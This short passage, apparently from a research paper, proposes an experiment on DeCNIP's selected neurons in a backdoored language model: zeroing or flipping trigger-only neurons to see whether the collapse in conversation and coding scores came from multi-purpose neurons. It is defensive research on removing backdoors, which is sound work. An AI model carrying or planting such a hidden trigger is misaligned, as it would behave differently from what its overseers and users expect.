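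DeCNIP's selected neurons would be well suited to testing how much it helps when neurons serve a single purpose. Researchers could use ordinary text to identify what each neuron does, then zero or flip those that respond only to the trigger. If conversation and coding scores stayed stable, the collapse seen when the selected neurons were set to zero would have come from a few that also serve other functions.
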